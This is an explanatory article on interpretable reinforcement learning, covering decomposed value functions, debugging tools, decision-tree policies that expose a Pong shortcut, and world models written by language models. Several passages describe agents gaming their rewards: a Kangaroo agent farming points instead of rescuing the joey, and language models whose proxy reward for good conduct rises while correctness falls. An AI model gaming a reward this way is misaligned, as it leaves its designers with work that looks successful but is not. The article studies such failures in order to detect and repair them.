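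### A robot that stands still

In an invented example, a robot receives a reward for progress and a penalty for falling. At some point in training, its value estimates are as follows.

| | Progress | Falling | Total | Total with falling weighted at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | +6 | −8 | −2 | +5.2 |
| Stand still | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |

The robot stands still because −1 is better than −2. From those totals alone, the engineer might suspect that the robot never discovered the reward for progress. The separate values rule this out, since the robot estimates +6 for progress, but the falling penalty outweighs it. The engineer can also calculate, without retraining, that the robot would advance if the weight on the falling penalty were below 6/7, or about 0.86.

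Saulières describes the reward difference explanation, which subtracts the values of one action from those of another, component by component. Standing still instead of advancing scores 7 higher on the falling component and 6 lower on the progress component. With many components, the list of differences gets long. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) describes a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. In several user studies, researchers have shown such breakdowns to lay people, mostly to find out whether they understand or trust the agent better.

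The numbers in the table hold only for the current policy. The −8 comes from a clumsy robot that falls often. After some practice, advancing might bring +15 for progress and −2 for falling, which beats standing still even at full weight, so the engineer would only need to lower the penalty for a while. If the engineer leaves the weight at 0.1 and continues training, the robot may instead learn to hurl itself forward, earning +9 for progress and −30 for falling. At that weight the total is +6, more than the +5.2 for careful walking. The engineer could not foresee this from the table, because the robot learned its values before any such policy existed. Separate values can show what holds the current agent back, but engineers still have to retrain it to find out what a different reward will produce.

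### Adding the split to a modern algorithm

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to agents that control motors and joints. Such an agent can't compare all its possible actions, because the force it applies to a joint can take any value in a continuous range. Actor-critic methods therefore use a policy network (the actor) to choose actions and a value network (the critic) to estimate how good they are. Training shifts the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly. The paper's method, SAC-D, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method that also rewards the agent for some randomness so that it doesn't settle on one behaviour too early.

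After training, the agent uses only the actor to choose actions. Strictly speaking, the critic is then no longer an interpretable internal model, just as a world model used only as a training simulator isn't one. But during training the critic determines the direction of every change to the policy, so it is worth checking when training fails.

SAC-D gives the critic one output per reward component, plus one for the randomness bonus, and sums them before updating the actor. A straightforward version performed clearly worse than SAC, so its developers made two corrections.

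SAC trains two critics and uses the lower value estimate to guard against overoptimism. SAC-D, which estimates the value of each reward component separately, takes all its estimates from the critic with the lower total. Suppose one critic estimates +6 for progress and −8 for falling, a total of −2, and the other estimates +4 and −5, a total of −1. SAC-D uses +6 and −8. Taking the lower estimate for each component would mix the two critics and give +4 and −8, for a total of −4, which is lower than either critic's total.

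The other correction uses an existing technique, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), to address interference between components in the shared network. An update that improves the estimate for one component can worsen the estimate for another, and a component with very large errors can dominate. CAGrad reweights the updates to help the component that is improving least.

They compared the methods on eight simulated control problems, with ten training runs each. With both corrections, SAC-D matched or beat SAC on every problem and did slightly better overall, though its scores varied more. But making the agent readable also created a training problem. Without CAGrad, SAC-D did much worse on Ant, a four-legged robot. Even an untrained Ant rarely ends an episode by failing, so the critic saw few cases where all future rewards were suddenly lost, and its errors in those cases were enormous.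 The group suspects that ordinary SAC suffers less because gains and costs partly cancel in the total.

The corrected SAC-D performs about as well as an ordinary agent but needs more computing time. On one of the walking problems, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D without CAGrad ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26.

### How much does each component matter?

A component can have a large value and still make no difference to what the agent does. If a robot receives a constant bonus for every second it exists, that value may dwarf the others, but small changes to its movements leave it the same. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure influence, which is how much the next adjustment to the policy would change if component $i$ disappeared:

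$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \big\rVert$$

Here $a$ is the policy's current action, $\lambda$ is a step size, and $Q_{\neg i}$ is the weighted sum without component $i$. The gradient $\nabla_a$ points in the direction where a small change to the action raises the value fastest, and the double bars mean length. Dividing each influence by the total gives its fraction. If the lengths for progress, falling and energy are 0.6, 1.2 and 0.2, falling has 60% of the influence.

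Subtracting $Q_{\neg i}$ from $Q$ leaves only $w_i Q_i$, so a component's influence is the strength of its own pull on the action, $\lambda\,|w_i|\,\lVert\nabla_a Q_i\rVert$. If there are only two components and the action is already the best compromise between them, their pulls cancel exactly and each has an influence of 50%, whatever their values. Influence also concerns only small changes to the present action, such as a robot leaning forward slightly, rather than larger changes such as starting to walk. An engineer should therefore read it alongside the values themselves.

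The group plotted influence during one run of Bipedal Walker Hardcore, in which a two-legged robot must cross pits and other obstacles. Progress had most of the influence except when the robot was close to falling into a pit and, later, when it got stuck in front of an obstacle. While it was stuck, the falling penalty dominated. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence until the end of training, which the group took as a possible sign that the agent relied on them too much.

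### What the builders diagnosed

SAC-D's developers used it to diagnose three problems, two of them in Lunar Lander. They trained an agent that could land and compared its predictions for each reward component with the rewards that followed. Near the end of each flight, all the predictions went flat. This was correct for most components but not for the landing reward, which the simulator gives only many steps after touchdown. Nothing the agent observes changes during the wait, so it cannot predict how soon the reward will come.

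The developers added an observation that counts the time since the lander stopped moving. To test it, they recorded 2,000 flights by the original agent and trained two new value functions on them, one with the timer and one without. On the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings, adding the timer reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the actual returns from 0.52 to nearly 1. The timer clearly improved the predictions, but the same policy flew the lander throughout the test, so the experiment doesn't show that the timer makes an agent land better. The error would also have been visible in an undivided value, since most of the other components were right, but the separate values allowed the developers to identify which reward to investigate.

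They also noticed that the estimate for crashing sometimes rose above zero. Crashing only ever brings a penalty, so a positive value is impossible, much like the bases in Tug of War that regained health. An undivided value would hide this error, because the total can properly be positive or negative. The developers capped the number that the critic learns from,

$$y_{\text{crash}} = \min\big(0,\; r_{\text{crash}} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\big)$$

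and penalised any positive estimates that remained. The values then stayed negative, but the agent learned no better than before. The error was also most pronounced when the developers cut the agent's store of past experience from a million steps to 20,000, and they used that setting to demonstrate the repair. Here a fault became visible and its repair made no difference to behaviour, which is a useful warning to anyone who counts impossible values as bugs.

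Bipedal Walker Hardcore is the best of the three cases. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so it learns about the penalty for falling long before it learns about progress. Early in training, the penalty had most of the influence, the estimates for progress were close to zero, and the robot stood still. The developers started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to nearly 1 over a million training steps. Over ten runs, robots trained this way made significantly more progress during the first 200,000 steps than robots with a constant weight.

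This repair changed the agent's behaviour, and the developers tested it against a control. It sped up learning, but SAC-D eventually learns both tasks without it. The control group also had separate value estimates, so the comparison tests the repair and not the method of finding it.

MacGlashan and colleagues, who built the tool, made all three diagnoses themselves on well-known test problems. They present them as illustrations and don't claim large improvements. They write that this way of working is more intuitive and needs less computation than trial and error, which may well be true, but they didn't give the same problems to engineers without separate values. Those engineers could have seen that the robot was standing still, and that it was making almost no progress, from a simple log of the reward earned from each component, which requires no separate value functions. The learned values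 add estimates of future reward and show how each component influences the policy, but it's unclear how often an engineer needs that information to think of lowering a penalty.

### Diagnosis without a readable part

Close study of an undivided value function can also reveal a fault. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines Crafty, an agent that collects items for one-time rewards. Its value estimate dropped to about zero once it had collected a diamond and few rewards remained. Losing health brought a penalty, but walking into lava ended the episode without one, and 69% of the recorded episodes ended in lava. Separate values for achievements and health might have shown the problem sooner, but the researchers found it by plotting the single value estimate over an episode and watching what the agent did.

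Many faults have nothing to do with the reward. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* presents a tool for finding such faults that doesn't require the agent to have any interpretable parts. RLExplorer records and checks the rewards, actions, observations and network weights during training. It warns the developer if, for example, the agent repeats one action more than ten times in an episode, the rate of random exploration falls too quickly, or training never updates the target network, a delayed copy of the value network that keeps learning stable. Each warning comes with likely causes and suggestions.

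RLExplorer's developers first tested it on 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The programs contained 12 known faults, and RLExplorer diagnosed 10 of them. It missed a wrongly computed discounted reward and a missing activation function in a network. It slowed training by 16% on average. It also warned of some problems that the original posts didn't mention. The developers judged these to be related to the known faults, but they couldn't measure the tool's false alarm rate without a complete list of the faults in each program.

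They then put five faults into a program that learns to balance a pole on a cart and asked 15 people with experience of reinforcement learning to find them. The participants had 15 minutes without the tool, then 10 minutes with it.

| | Without RLExplorer | With RLExplorer |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average number of new faults diagnosed | 0.87 | 3.13 |

Six participants found no faults by hand, while every participant found at least one using RLExplorer ($p = 0.002$). The difference is striking, but the design favours the tool. Everyone worked by hand first, so they had already spent a quarter of an hour on the program before they could use RLExplorer. Its developers gave a standard introduction and allowed less time for the second stage, but neither step removes that advantage. They should have let half the participants start with the tool. They also marked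 the places in the code where the faults were, which leaves out much of the work of debugging, and they chose kinds of fault that the tool checks for. Participants had to name the cause of each fault but not repair it.

Even so, people other than RLExplorer's builders used it on faults with known answers, and the evidence for SAC-D includes no such test. The two approaches probably suit different problems. For the robot that stands still, RLExplorer might warn that the agent is stuck at a low reward and suggest more exploration, which is correct but doesn't point to the penalty for falling. If a program picks its actions with the wrong network, separate values may look odd without showing why. A fair comparison would give each developer both kinds of fault and one of three aids: the separate values, RLExplorer, or a plain log of each reward component.

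### Newer uses of separate values

A Q-learning agent chooses its actions directly from the component values, so an engineer can try to correct its behaviour by changing how those values are combined. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) did this in *Strategy Masking* with an agent that plays Coup, a card game in which players can claim cards they don't hold. The agent learned separate values for winning, successful lies, successful challenges, and tricking opponents into false challenges. A win earned 10 points and each of the others earned 1. After training, the researchers could set the weight of the lying component to zero, or make it negative to punish lies. They report that this made agents more honest without compromising their ability to win.

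The mask removes only the points that the designers attached to lying. Suppose a bluff has a value of 0.8 for lying and 4 for winning, while an honest move has 0 and 4.5. The agent bluffs without the mask and plays honestly with it. But if the bluff is worth 5 for winning, the agent bluffs either way, because a lie that helps to win also counts under "winning". The component names describe what the designers reward, not every effect of an action. Keane and colleagues also point out that their proof of convergence covers the masked sum but not components that had zero weight during training.

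In robotics, the training procedure often uses the separate values. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) uses them to calculate how each reward term would change the policy. Two terms conflict if their changes point in partly opposite directions. If a task reward conflicts with a term that only regularises the movement, such as a penalty for high torque, the method removes the part of the regulariser's change that works against the task. For example, if the task reward's change is (1, 0) and the regulariser's is (−0.5, 1), the regulariser's becomes (0, 1). This correction is automatic, so it doesn't depend on anyone looking at the values. On 13 simulated robot tasks, the method improved performance by an average of 4.6% over the standard method, with larger gains where the conflicts were stronger. This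 suggests that the standing robot's problem, in which one part of a reward blocks another, is common.

The same is true of other robots with separate critics. *APEX* (2025) uses one critic for completing the task and another for imitating an expert's style, to make a legged robot less sensitive to hand-tuned reward weights. In *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026), a humanoid robot with two critics reached 65.2% of its targets, compared with 53.8% for one with a single critic. Each result came from a single training run, and the runs also differed in their update rule and reward weights, so the paper acknowledges that the critics may not explain the difference.

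Other work makes the separate values easier to obtain or more detailed. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite an existing reward function as a list of named components, which could help when the designer never separated the reward. An engineer can check the rewrite by confirming that the components add up to the original reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each component's value by time step. For the standing robot, this would show whether the expected fall comes immediately or after twenty steps, which suggest different repairs.

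Developers of language models now face the same difficulty, because they often train with several rewards at once. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a weighted sum of rewards for correct answers and for signs of good conduct, such as avoiding redundant steps. Signs of good conduct are often easier to produce than correct answers, so the total can rise while the model becomes less correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) proposes a warning sign. The method keeps a separate training signal for each subtask and tracks how often the signals differ on whether an attempt was better or worse than expected. If these differences collapse while the total reward keeps improving, the model probably relies on a single skill. A developer would still have to check the separate subtasks to see which skills it has lost.

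## Can people find and correct a wrong goal in a readable policy?

The robot that stood still was visibly failing. Other agents earn almost all the available reward by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts success in training but isn't what the task is about. Their value estimates may also be accurate, so an engineer has no reason to worry until conditions change and the agent fails. To find the shortcut before then, someone has to work out which quantities the policy uses to choose its actions.

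In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) describe such a shortcut in Pong, a video game on which researchers had trained agents for about a decade. They built an agent whose policy is a decision tree over named objects, noticed that the tree relied on the wrong object, and removed that object. The repaired agent could then play a version of the game that the original could not.

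### From the screen to a decision tree

Their agents, known as Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents or SCoBots, turn images into actions in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects in the latest frames, with properties such as class, position, previous position, size and colour.
2. A set of fixed functions calculates relations, such as the vertical distance from the paddle to the ball or the speed of the ball.
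3. A decision tree chooses an action from these quantities.

The list of objects and the list of relations are both concept bottlenecks, because nothing else reaches the tree. Engineers can delete entries from either list before training. They can also use the entries to write extra rewards, such as a small penalty for being far from the ball.

The relations matter because each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one quantity with a fixed number. A tree given only the heights of the ball and the paddle needs many tests to determine which is higher, but one test is enough if it is given the difference between them. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse on 6 of 9 Atari games. Neural networks given the same objects did noticeably worse on only one, since a network can compute the relations from the objects.

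Only the third step involved learning in these experiments. The researchers chose the relation functions, and a program called OCAtari supplied nearly perfect object lists by reading the game's memory. Neural networks are easier to train by trial and error than trees, so the researchers first trained the action selector as a small network with two layers of 64 units, then distilled it into a tree with VIPER, a method Bastani and colleagues published in 2018.

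The obvious way to distil a network is to record its games and fit a tree to its choices. But the tree copies imperfectly, and after a few wrong moves it may reach states that the network never visited and the examples don't cover. VIPER therefore also collects examples from the tree's own games, using a loop that Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, describe:

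1. The network plays, and the program records each state and the network's action.
2. The program fits a tree to these examples.
3. The tree plays, and the program records the states it reaches, including those that result from its mistakes.
4. The program looks up what the network would have done in each of those states and adds the answers to the examples.
5. It fits a new tree to all the examples and returns to step 3.
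6. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the tree that plays best.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly. The weight is the average value of the available actions minus the value of the worst one:

$$w(s) = \mathbb{E}_a[Q(s,a)] - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If the ball is far away and the three actions have values of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61, the weight is 0.01. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the values are 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6, the weight is 0.6, so this example counts 60 times as much. The few tests in a small tree then go to the moments that decide points. In practice the weighting may matter less than this suggests. Kohler and colleagues got equally good trees without it on the standard version of Pong, although Bastani and colleagues had found that it gave smaller trees on their own version.

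The finished tree then replaces the network and plays the game itself, so it is an interpretable internal model.

### The wrong paddle

In Pong, two paddles face each other and move up and down to return a ball. The best possible score is 21 and the worst is −21. A SCoBot that received no guidance from the researchers averaged 17.2, slightly more than a pixel-based neural agent, which averaged 16.4.

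Delfosse and colleagues traced the path through this agent's tree for a single moment of play and found that the agent based its action on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's movement explained this, because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of play by a random agent, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The paddle may even have been a more reliable guide than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

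The researchers tested this by changing the game. In one version, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In another, it stops moving after returning the ball, so its height no longer matches the ball's as the ball approaches the agent. Without further training, both the SCoBot and the neural agent fell to the level of random play when the opponent was invisible. The neural agent therefore also depended on seeing the opponent, although importance maps, a post hoc method, had highlighted the ball and both paddles.

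To repair the SCoBot, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new agent scored 17.5 in the original game and could also play against the invisible opponent. The original fault was visible before anyone had seen the agent fail.

However, the tree is weaker evidence about the network it came from. VIPER fits the tree to games in which the ball and the opponent are almost always at the same height, so testing either height reproduces the network's choices almost equally well. The tree could therefore refer to the opponent even if the network followed the ball, or to the ball even if the network followed the opponent. Reading the tree gave a correct account of the tree itself, but only the changed game could show that neural agents also depended on the opponent.

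The high scores also show that the reward did not distinguish the two strategies. The agent that follows the opponent is wrong only because people meant it to learn something else. Someone reading the tree therefore has to know which dependence is unwanted. That is easy in Pong but may not be easy in a game where nobody knows the best strategy.

### Would an ordinary network have been harder to repair?

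A fair control would be a pixel-based neural agent that never sees the opponent during training. The researchers already had a version of the game with the opponent hidden, so they could have trained one on it, but they don't report doing so. The repaired SCoBot shows that an agent can learn to play without seeing the opponent. A pixel-based agent would also have to learn to find the flickering ball, but it might well succeed.

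To make the repair, the researchers retrained the small neural network without the opponent among its inputs, then distilled it into a tree again. They could have skipped the distillation and let the network play. The repair required named inputs, so that they could delete one, but it didn't require the tree's readable rule for choosing actions.

There is a stronger case that the tree helped people discover the shortcut. Many researchers had trained neural agents on Pong, and some had studied them with importance maps, yet Delfosse and colleagues describe the shortcut as previously unknown. However, the test that confirmed it works on any agent. Pong has only three moving objects, so an engineer who hid each in turn would have found the same dependence without a tree. In a game with thirty objects, the engineer would also have 435 pairs to hide, and a tree could help them decide what to try.

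The people who built the agent also found and repaired the fault. They chose which concepts to delete and wrote the extra rewards themselves, though they designed the method for an outside expert to do this. No one has tested whether someone else could find the wrong paddle in the same tree, or how long it would take.

### Rewards for the wrong thing

Deleting an input doesn't fix a faulty reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue her joey, but an unguided SCoBot stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys, which can earn more points. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the guided agent completed the level every time.

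The extra reward gave the agent most of the route, since it rewarded moving left on some floors, moving right on the others, and climbing throughout. The unguided SCoBots and the neural agents didn't receive this reward. A program can calculate it from the game's memory for any agent, so a fair comparison would give it to a neural agent too.

In Skiing, the reward is sensible but comes too late. The agent loses points for every second on the slope and receives a large reward at the end for all the gates it has passed, so it has great difficulty learning which of its earlier movements earned that reward. When the researchers added a reward based on the horizontal distance to the next two flags, the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed, and the agent scored −6,530 points, about 83% of the way from random play (−17,098) to the human score (−4,336).

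The concepts were useful here because they made the rewards easy to write. But people could see the original failures, and the new one that the first repair in Skiing caused, from the agents' behaviour and scores without reading a tree.

Guidance can also remove something the agent needs. In Boxing, the unguided SCoBot scored 97.1 and the guided one 69.0. The researchers had deleted the boxers' previous positions and left out every relation that measures speed, so the guided agent had no direct information about movement. The missing information probably explains at least part of the lower score, although they didn't test this. An engineer who deletes a concept that seems irrelevant therefore needs to check the agent's performance as well as its tree.

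### Editing a policy as a program

Retraining is an indirect way to change one dependence in a policy. Kohler and colleagues built INTERPRETER, which distils a neural policy into a short Python program that people can edit by hand. It uses the same loop as VIPER, with ten rounds of 10,000 steps each, but the tests in its decision trees can also use the difference between two quantities, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's. These differences replace the relation functions that people had to write for SCoBots. INTERPRETER also discards quantities that never change, such as the positions of ladders, and then converts the best tree into if-else statements. The process takes a few minutes.

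The group edited the resulting programs for three games. The sizes count every node in the tree, both tests and actions.

| Game | Edit | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | A line at the top of a 32-node program moves the submarine up when the first diver's horizontal position is above zero | The agent saves at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6% |
| Pong | The ball's height replaces the opponent's in one of six tests | Performance is unchanged in the original game and no longer drops when the opponent stops moving |
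| Tennis | A new test chooses between two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net | The combination beats single programs with 32 and 64 nodes |

The Pong edit is the best demonstration of a readable policy in these studies. One branch of the program moved the paddle down if the opponent's height was at most 0.25 and up otherwise. The researchers replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height and kept the threshold, without retraining anything. This works because of the same correlation that created the shortcut. In the original game the ball is almost always at the opponent's height, so the edited program makes almost the same moves. In the altered game, it follows the ball.

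An engineer could try the same substitution on a neural network that receives named objects, by feeding it the ball's height in place of the opponent's, without understanding how the network works. Kohler and colleagues don't report this control, so the experiment can't show whether the repair needed a readable program or only named inputs. They also knew what to look for, because earlier work on SCoBots had identified the opponent as the problem.

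The Seaquest edit relies even less on the program. The game doesn't reward the agent for each diver it saves, so neither the network nor the program had learned to bring divers to the surface. The new line comes before all the others and overrides them. It would have the same effect in front of an opaque network, as long as the divers' positions were available. The Tennis example divides a task rather than correcting a policy, because the group had to distil two new programs.

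A short program can also be hard to understand. One test in the Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's height and checks whether the result is more than 1.24. A person can do this calculation by hand, so the test is simulatable, but the result has no obvious meaning, and an engineer would have trouble deciding whether such a line was a fault. The Pong program has fewer objects, so there are fewer ways for it to make odd comparisons.

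The group also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate how well they could explain, follow, trust and correct each of four Pong policies. INTERPRETER's program received the best ratings. The other policies included a set of polynomial equations and a SCoBot policy made up of very long rules, so it is not surprising that participants preferred twenty lines of Python. Participants rated how easily they could correct each policy but did not have to correct one.

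### What a readable policy costs in performance

Easier repairs may not justify using a readable policy if it plays much worse than an ordinary one, but the SCoBot results look encouraging. The neural agents in the table learned from pixels with the same training algorithm. Each result for a trained agent is an average over three training runs.

| Game | Neural agent | SCoBot without guidance | SCoBot with guidance | Human |
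|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as neural agents. But the SCoBots received nearly perfect object lists, while the neural agents had to find the objects themselves. The neural agents in the comparison were also far from the best available. Others that the same researchers trained scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix, much more than any of their SCoBots, using an older version of the games and different settings. The older version is less random, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests the ranking depends heavily on the setup.

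INTERPRETER allows a cleaner comparison because it measures each program against the network it imitates. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games, and 16 nodes were enough in Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. Some programs may do better than their networks because a small tree cannot copy every erratic choice, but Kohler and colleagues don't test this explanation. Trees that could not subtract one quantity from another never came close to their networks on the Atari games, whatever their size.

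The programs did worse when the task required finer control. They matched the networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper, which have to keep their balance. In Tennis, no single program reached the network's score. Larger trees may close some of these gaps, but they would be harder to read. Kohler and colleagues criticize VIPER for this reason, since its trees can grow too large to follow by hand.

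The disadvantage of a readable policy therefore seems small in games with a few objects and simple decisions, and large for walking robots. Engineers also have to provide the objects and sometimes the relations. But training can be quicker. The guided SCoBots needed about 7.5 hours on average, compared with 10.8 for the neural agents. In Seaquest, however, an unguided SCoBot took 25 hours because the program had to calculate relations among many objects at every step.

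### Do readable policies survive other changes?

Pong might be an unusual game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games, using HackAtari, a collection of altered games that grew out of the same line of research. Most of the variations should be no harder for a person than the original game. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, one variation stops all the cars. Another removes the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo, and a third moves the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels.

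The researchers trained the agents on the original games only and measured the relative change in score, after subtracting what a random agent earns:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

Here $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the random agent's score. If the agent's score falls from 100 to 60 while the random agent's score stays at 20, the change is $(40 - 80)/80$, or −50%.

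All the agent types lost performance overall. SCoBots lost the least, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games that the researchers examined most closely. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that work with objects, since their policies don't depend on the exact pixels, but these agents all lost heavily on most changes to how a game works. IMPALA, an opaque agent, still scored above human experts on average in the altered games. An engineer might therefore choose IMPALA for the highest score after a change, even though a SCoBot would have the smallest relative drop.

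More than 120 people played 15 of the games, each practising one game for 10 to 15 minutes before trying its variation. Scores rose on 13 games but fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. This supports the claim that most of the changes make the games easier, at least for people.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents which fail in an easier game must have learned a shortcut. This is convincing in Pong, because the change removes one specific cue. It is less certain in other games. A Freeway agent, for example, might track the right cars but still fail when they stop, because it has learned thresholds that only suit moving traffic. The fix would then be to train the agent with stationary cars, whereas the fix for a true shortcut would be to remove the misleading cue.

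A readable policy could help to distinguish these cases, because an engineer could check whether the tree tests an irrelevant object or a relevant one with an unsuitable threshold. To test this benefit directly, people would read the trees and predict which variations will break each agent before anyone runs the agents on them. The study compared scores, so it shows that readable policies often fail under new conditions but not whether a reader could have predicted the failures.

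### When the agent learns its own concepts

SCoBots and INTERPRETER both start with concepts that people have defined, and defining them for a new environment takes a lot of work. The meaning of a concept can also change from game to game. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" is only useful if the player is on the same floor as the ladder. In Skiing, "left of the flag" has to apply before the skier reaches the flag. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent learn these meanings through play.

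A person or a language model still supplies the rules, such as "if the player is left of a ladder, go right". For each spatial concept, a small neural network receives the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is the degree to which the concept applies. If training pursued only reward, nothing would stop the network for "left" from learning the meaning of "right". A language model therefore also writes a rough definition of each concept as a piece of code, and the training penalises disagreement with it:

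$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \Big(1 - \gamma\,\frac{t}{T}\Big)\, c\, L_{\text{concept}}$$

The coefficient $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$ controls how much the penalty shrinks between the start of training and its last step, $T$. This $\gamma$ is not a discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty falls to half its initial strength halfway through training and to zero at the end.

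The agent needs some freedom to depart from the rough definitions. In a simplified Kangaroo without enemies, an agent that used a language model's definitions unchanged scored 910 or 1,112 points, depending on the language model. GRAIL adapted the same definitions and scored 3,625 and 3,540, close to the 3,683 of an agent with expert-written concepts. Without a penalty for disagreeing with the definitions, the score was only 1,280.

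That freedom also lets a concept lose the meaning its name suggests. Shindo and colleagues show cases in Kangaroo where "left of the ladder" becomes active for a player on a different floor. In other cases, "on the ladder" responds mostly to the top floor, even when the relevant ladder is further down. They suspect the large reward for reaching the top causes this. Such errors recur but don't affect every concept, and they typically appear when $c$ is too low. The agents can still earn reasonable scores, so the scores don't reveal the problem.

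Someone who reads only the rules would be misled, because the rule "if left of the ladder, go right" looks correct and the mistake is in the concept "left of the ladder". Each concept depends on two numbers, so the researchers could draw it as a map of the screen and see where it was active. The fault was visible in these maps. The researchers leave eliminating such errors to future work.

In the full game, the rules control only part of the behaviour. GRAIL mixes the rule-based policy with an ordinary neural one:

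$$\pi = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}} + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{rules}}$$

Suppose the neural policy gives jumping a probability of 0.9, the rules give it 0.2, and the neural policy's weight, $\beta$, is 0.7. The agent then jumps with a probability of 0.69, mostly because of the neural policy, which nobody can read. An agent with a sensible rule may also fail to achieve what the rule is for. In Seaquest, the agent with hand-written concepts scored 4,706 points but never rescued all six divers, although its rules refer to divers by name. One version of GRAIL completed this rescue about once per episode. In Kangaroo, the agent with hand-written concepts reached the joey 3.48 times per episode, against 0.79 for the highest-scoring GRAIL agent.

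GRAIL still takes its objects from OCAtari. An agent that has to find objects itself could make errors before it applies any concept or rule. Delfosse and colleagues simulated such errors by hiding 5% of objects at random and shifting positions by a few pixels. Performance held up in every game except Kangaroo, but they tested object-based neural networks, not the distilled trees. Random errors are also relatively harmless because they tend to average out over several frames, whereas a learned extractor may make the same mistake every time, such as confusing two similar objects. Performance dropped when researchers replaced OCAtari with a learned extractor after training, although training the agent together with the extractor's output has since improved the results.

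An extractor can also leave out an object. In Ms. Pac-Man, it may treat the maze walls as background, and in Seaquest, it may omit the oxygen gauge. No rule can then refer to the missing object, so reading or editing the policy will not reveal the omission. The engineer would have to compare the extractor's list of objects with the screen.

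## Are readable world models easier to test, repair and update?

Kohler and colleagues repaired a Pong policy by changing one quantity in one line of a program. Engineers would like to repair world models the same way. The developers of the Tug of War agent could see that it wrongly predicted rising base health, but a neural network made those predictions, so they had no line to correct. If the transition model had been a program, they could have looked for the statement that calculates health. Language models can now write such programs from recorded play, and several groups have built agents that use these programs to plan.

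### How a language model writes a world model

The program takes the present state and an action and returns the next state. Most methods produce it with some version of this loop:

1. The agent records transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. A language model reads some of them and writes a program that might explain them.
3. A computer runs the program on the recorded transitions and collects the mismatches, where the prediction differs from what happened.
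4. The language model receives the program and the mismatches, and revises the program.
5. A planner runs the program forward to search for good actions. The agent carries out the plan, and any new mismatch sends the process back to step 4.

In the paddle game, the first draft might simply add the ball's velocity to its position. A ball 2 units from the left wall, moving left at 5 units per step, would then end up at −3, outside the court. The recording has it at 3, moving right. The language model could fix this with two lines:

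```python
if x < 0:
    x, vx = -x, -vx
```

It could also add a special case for a ball at position 2 with velocity −5. Both revisions remove the mismatch, but the special case will fail on the next ball. A person who reads the code can tell them apart immediately. Testing on transitions that the language model never saw would also expose the special case, but that test works just as well on a neural network. Code has the advantage after the test fails, because it is easier to find out why.

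*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses this loop in TheoryCoder, an agent for puzzle games on a grid. TheoryCoder's world model has two levels. People write the upper level, which lists abstract actions such as "push a box into a hole", along with their conditions and effects. The language model GPT-4o writes the lower level, a Python program that predicts the result of a single key press. A planner finds a sequence of abstract actions, then a search uses the Python program to find the key presses for each one.

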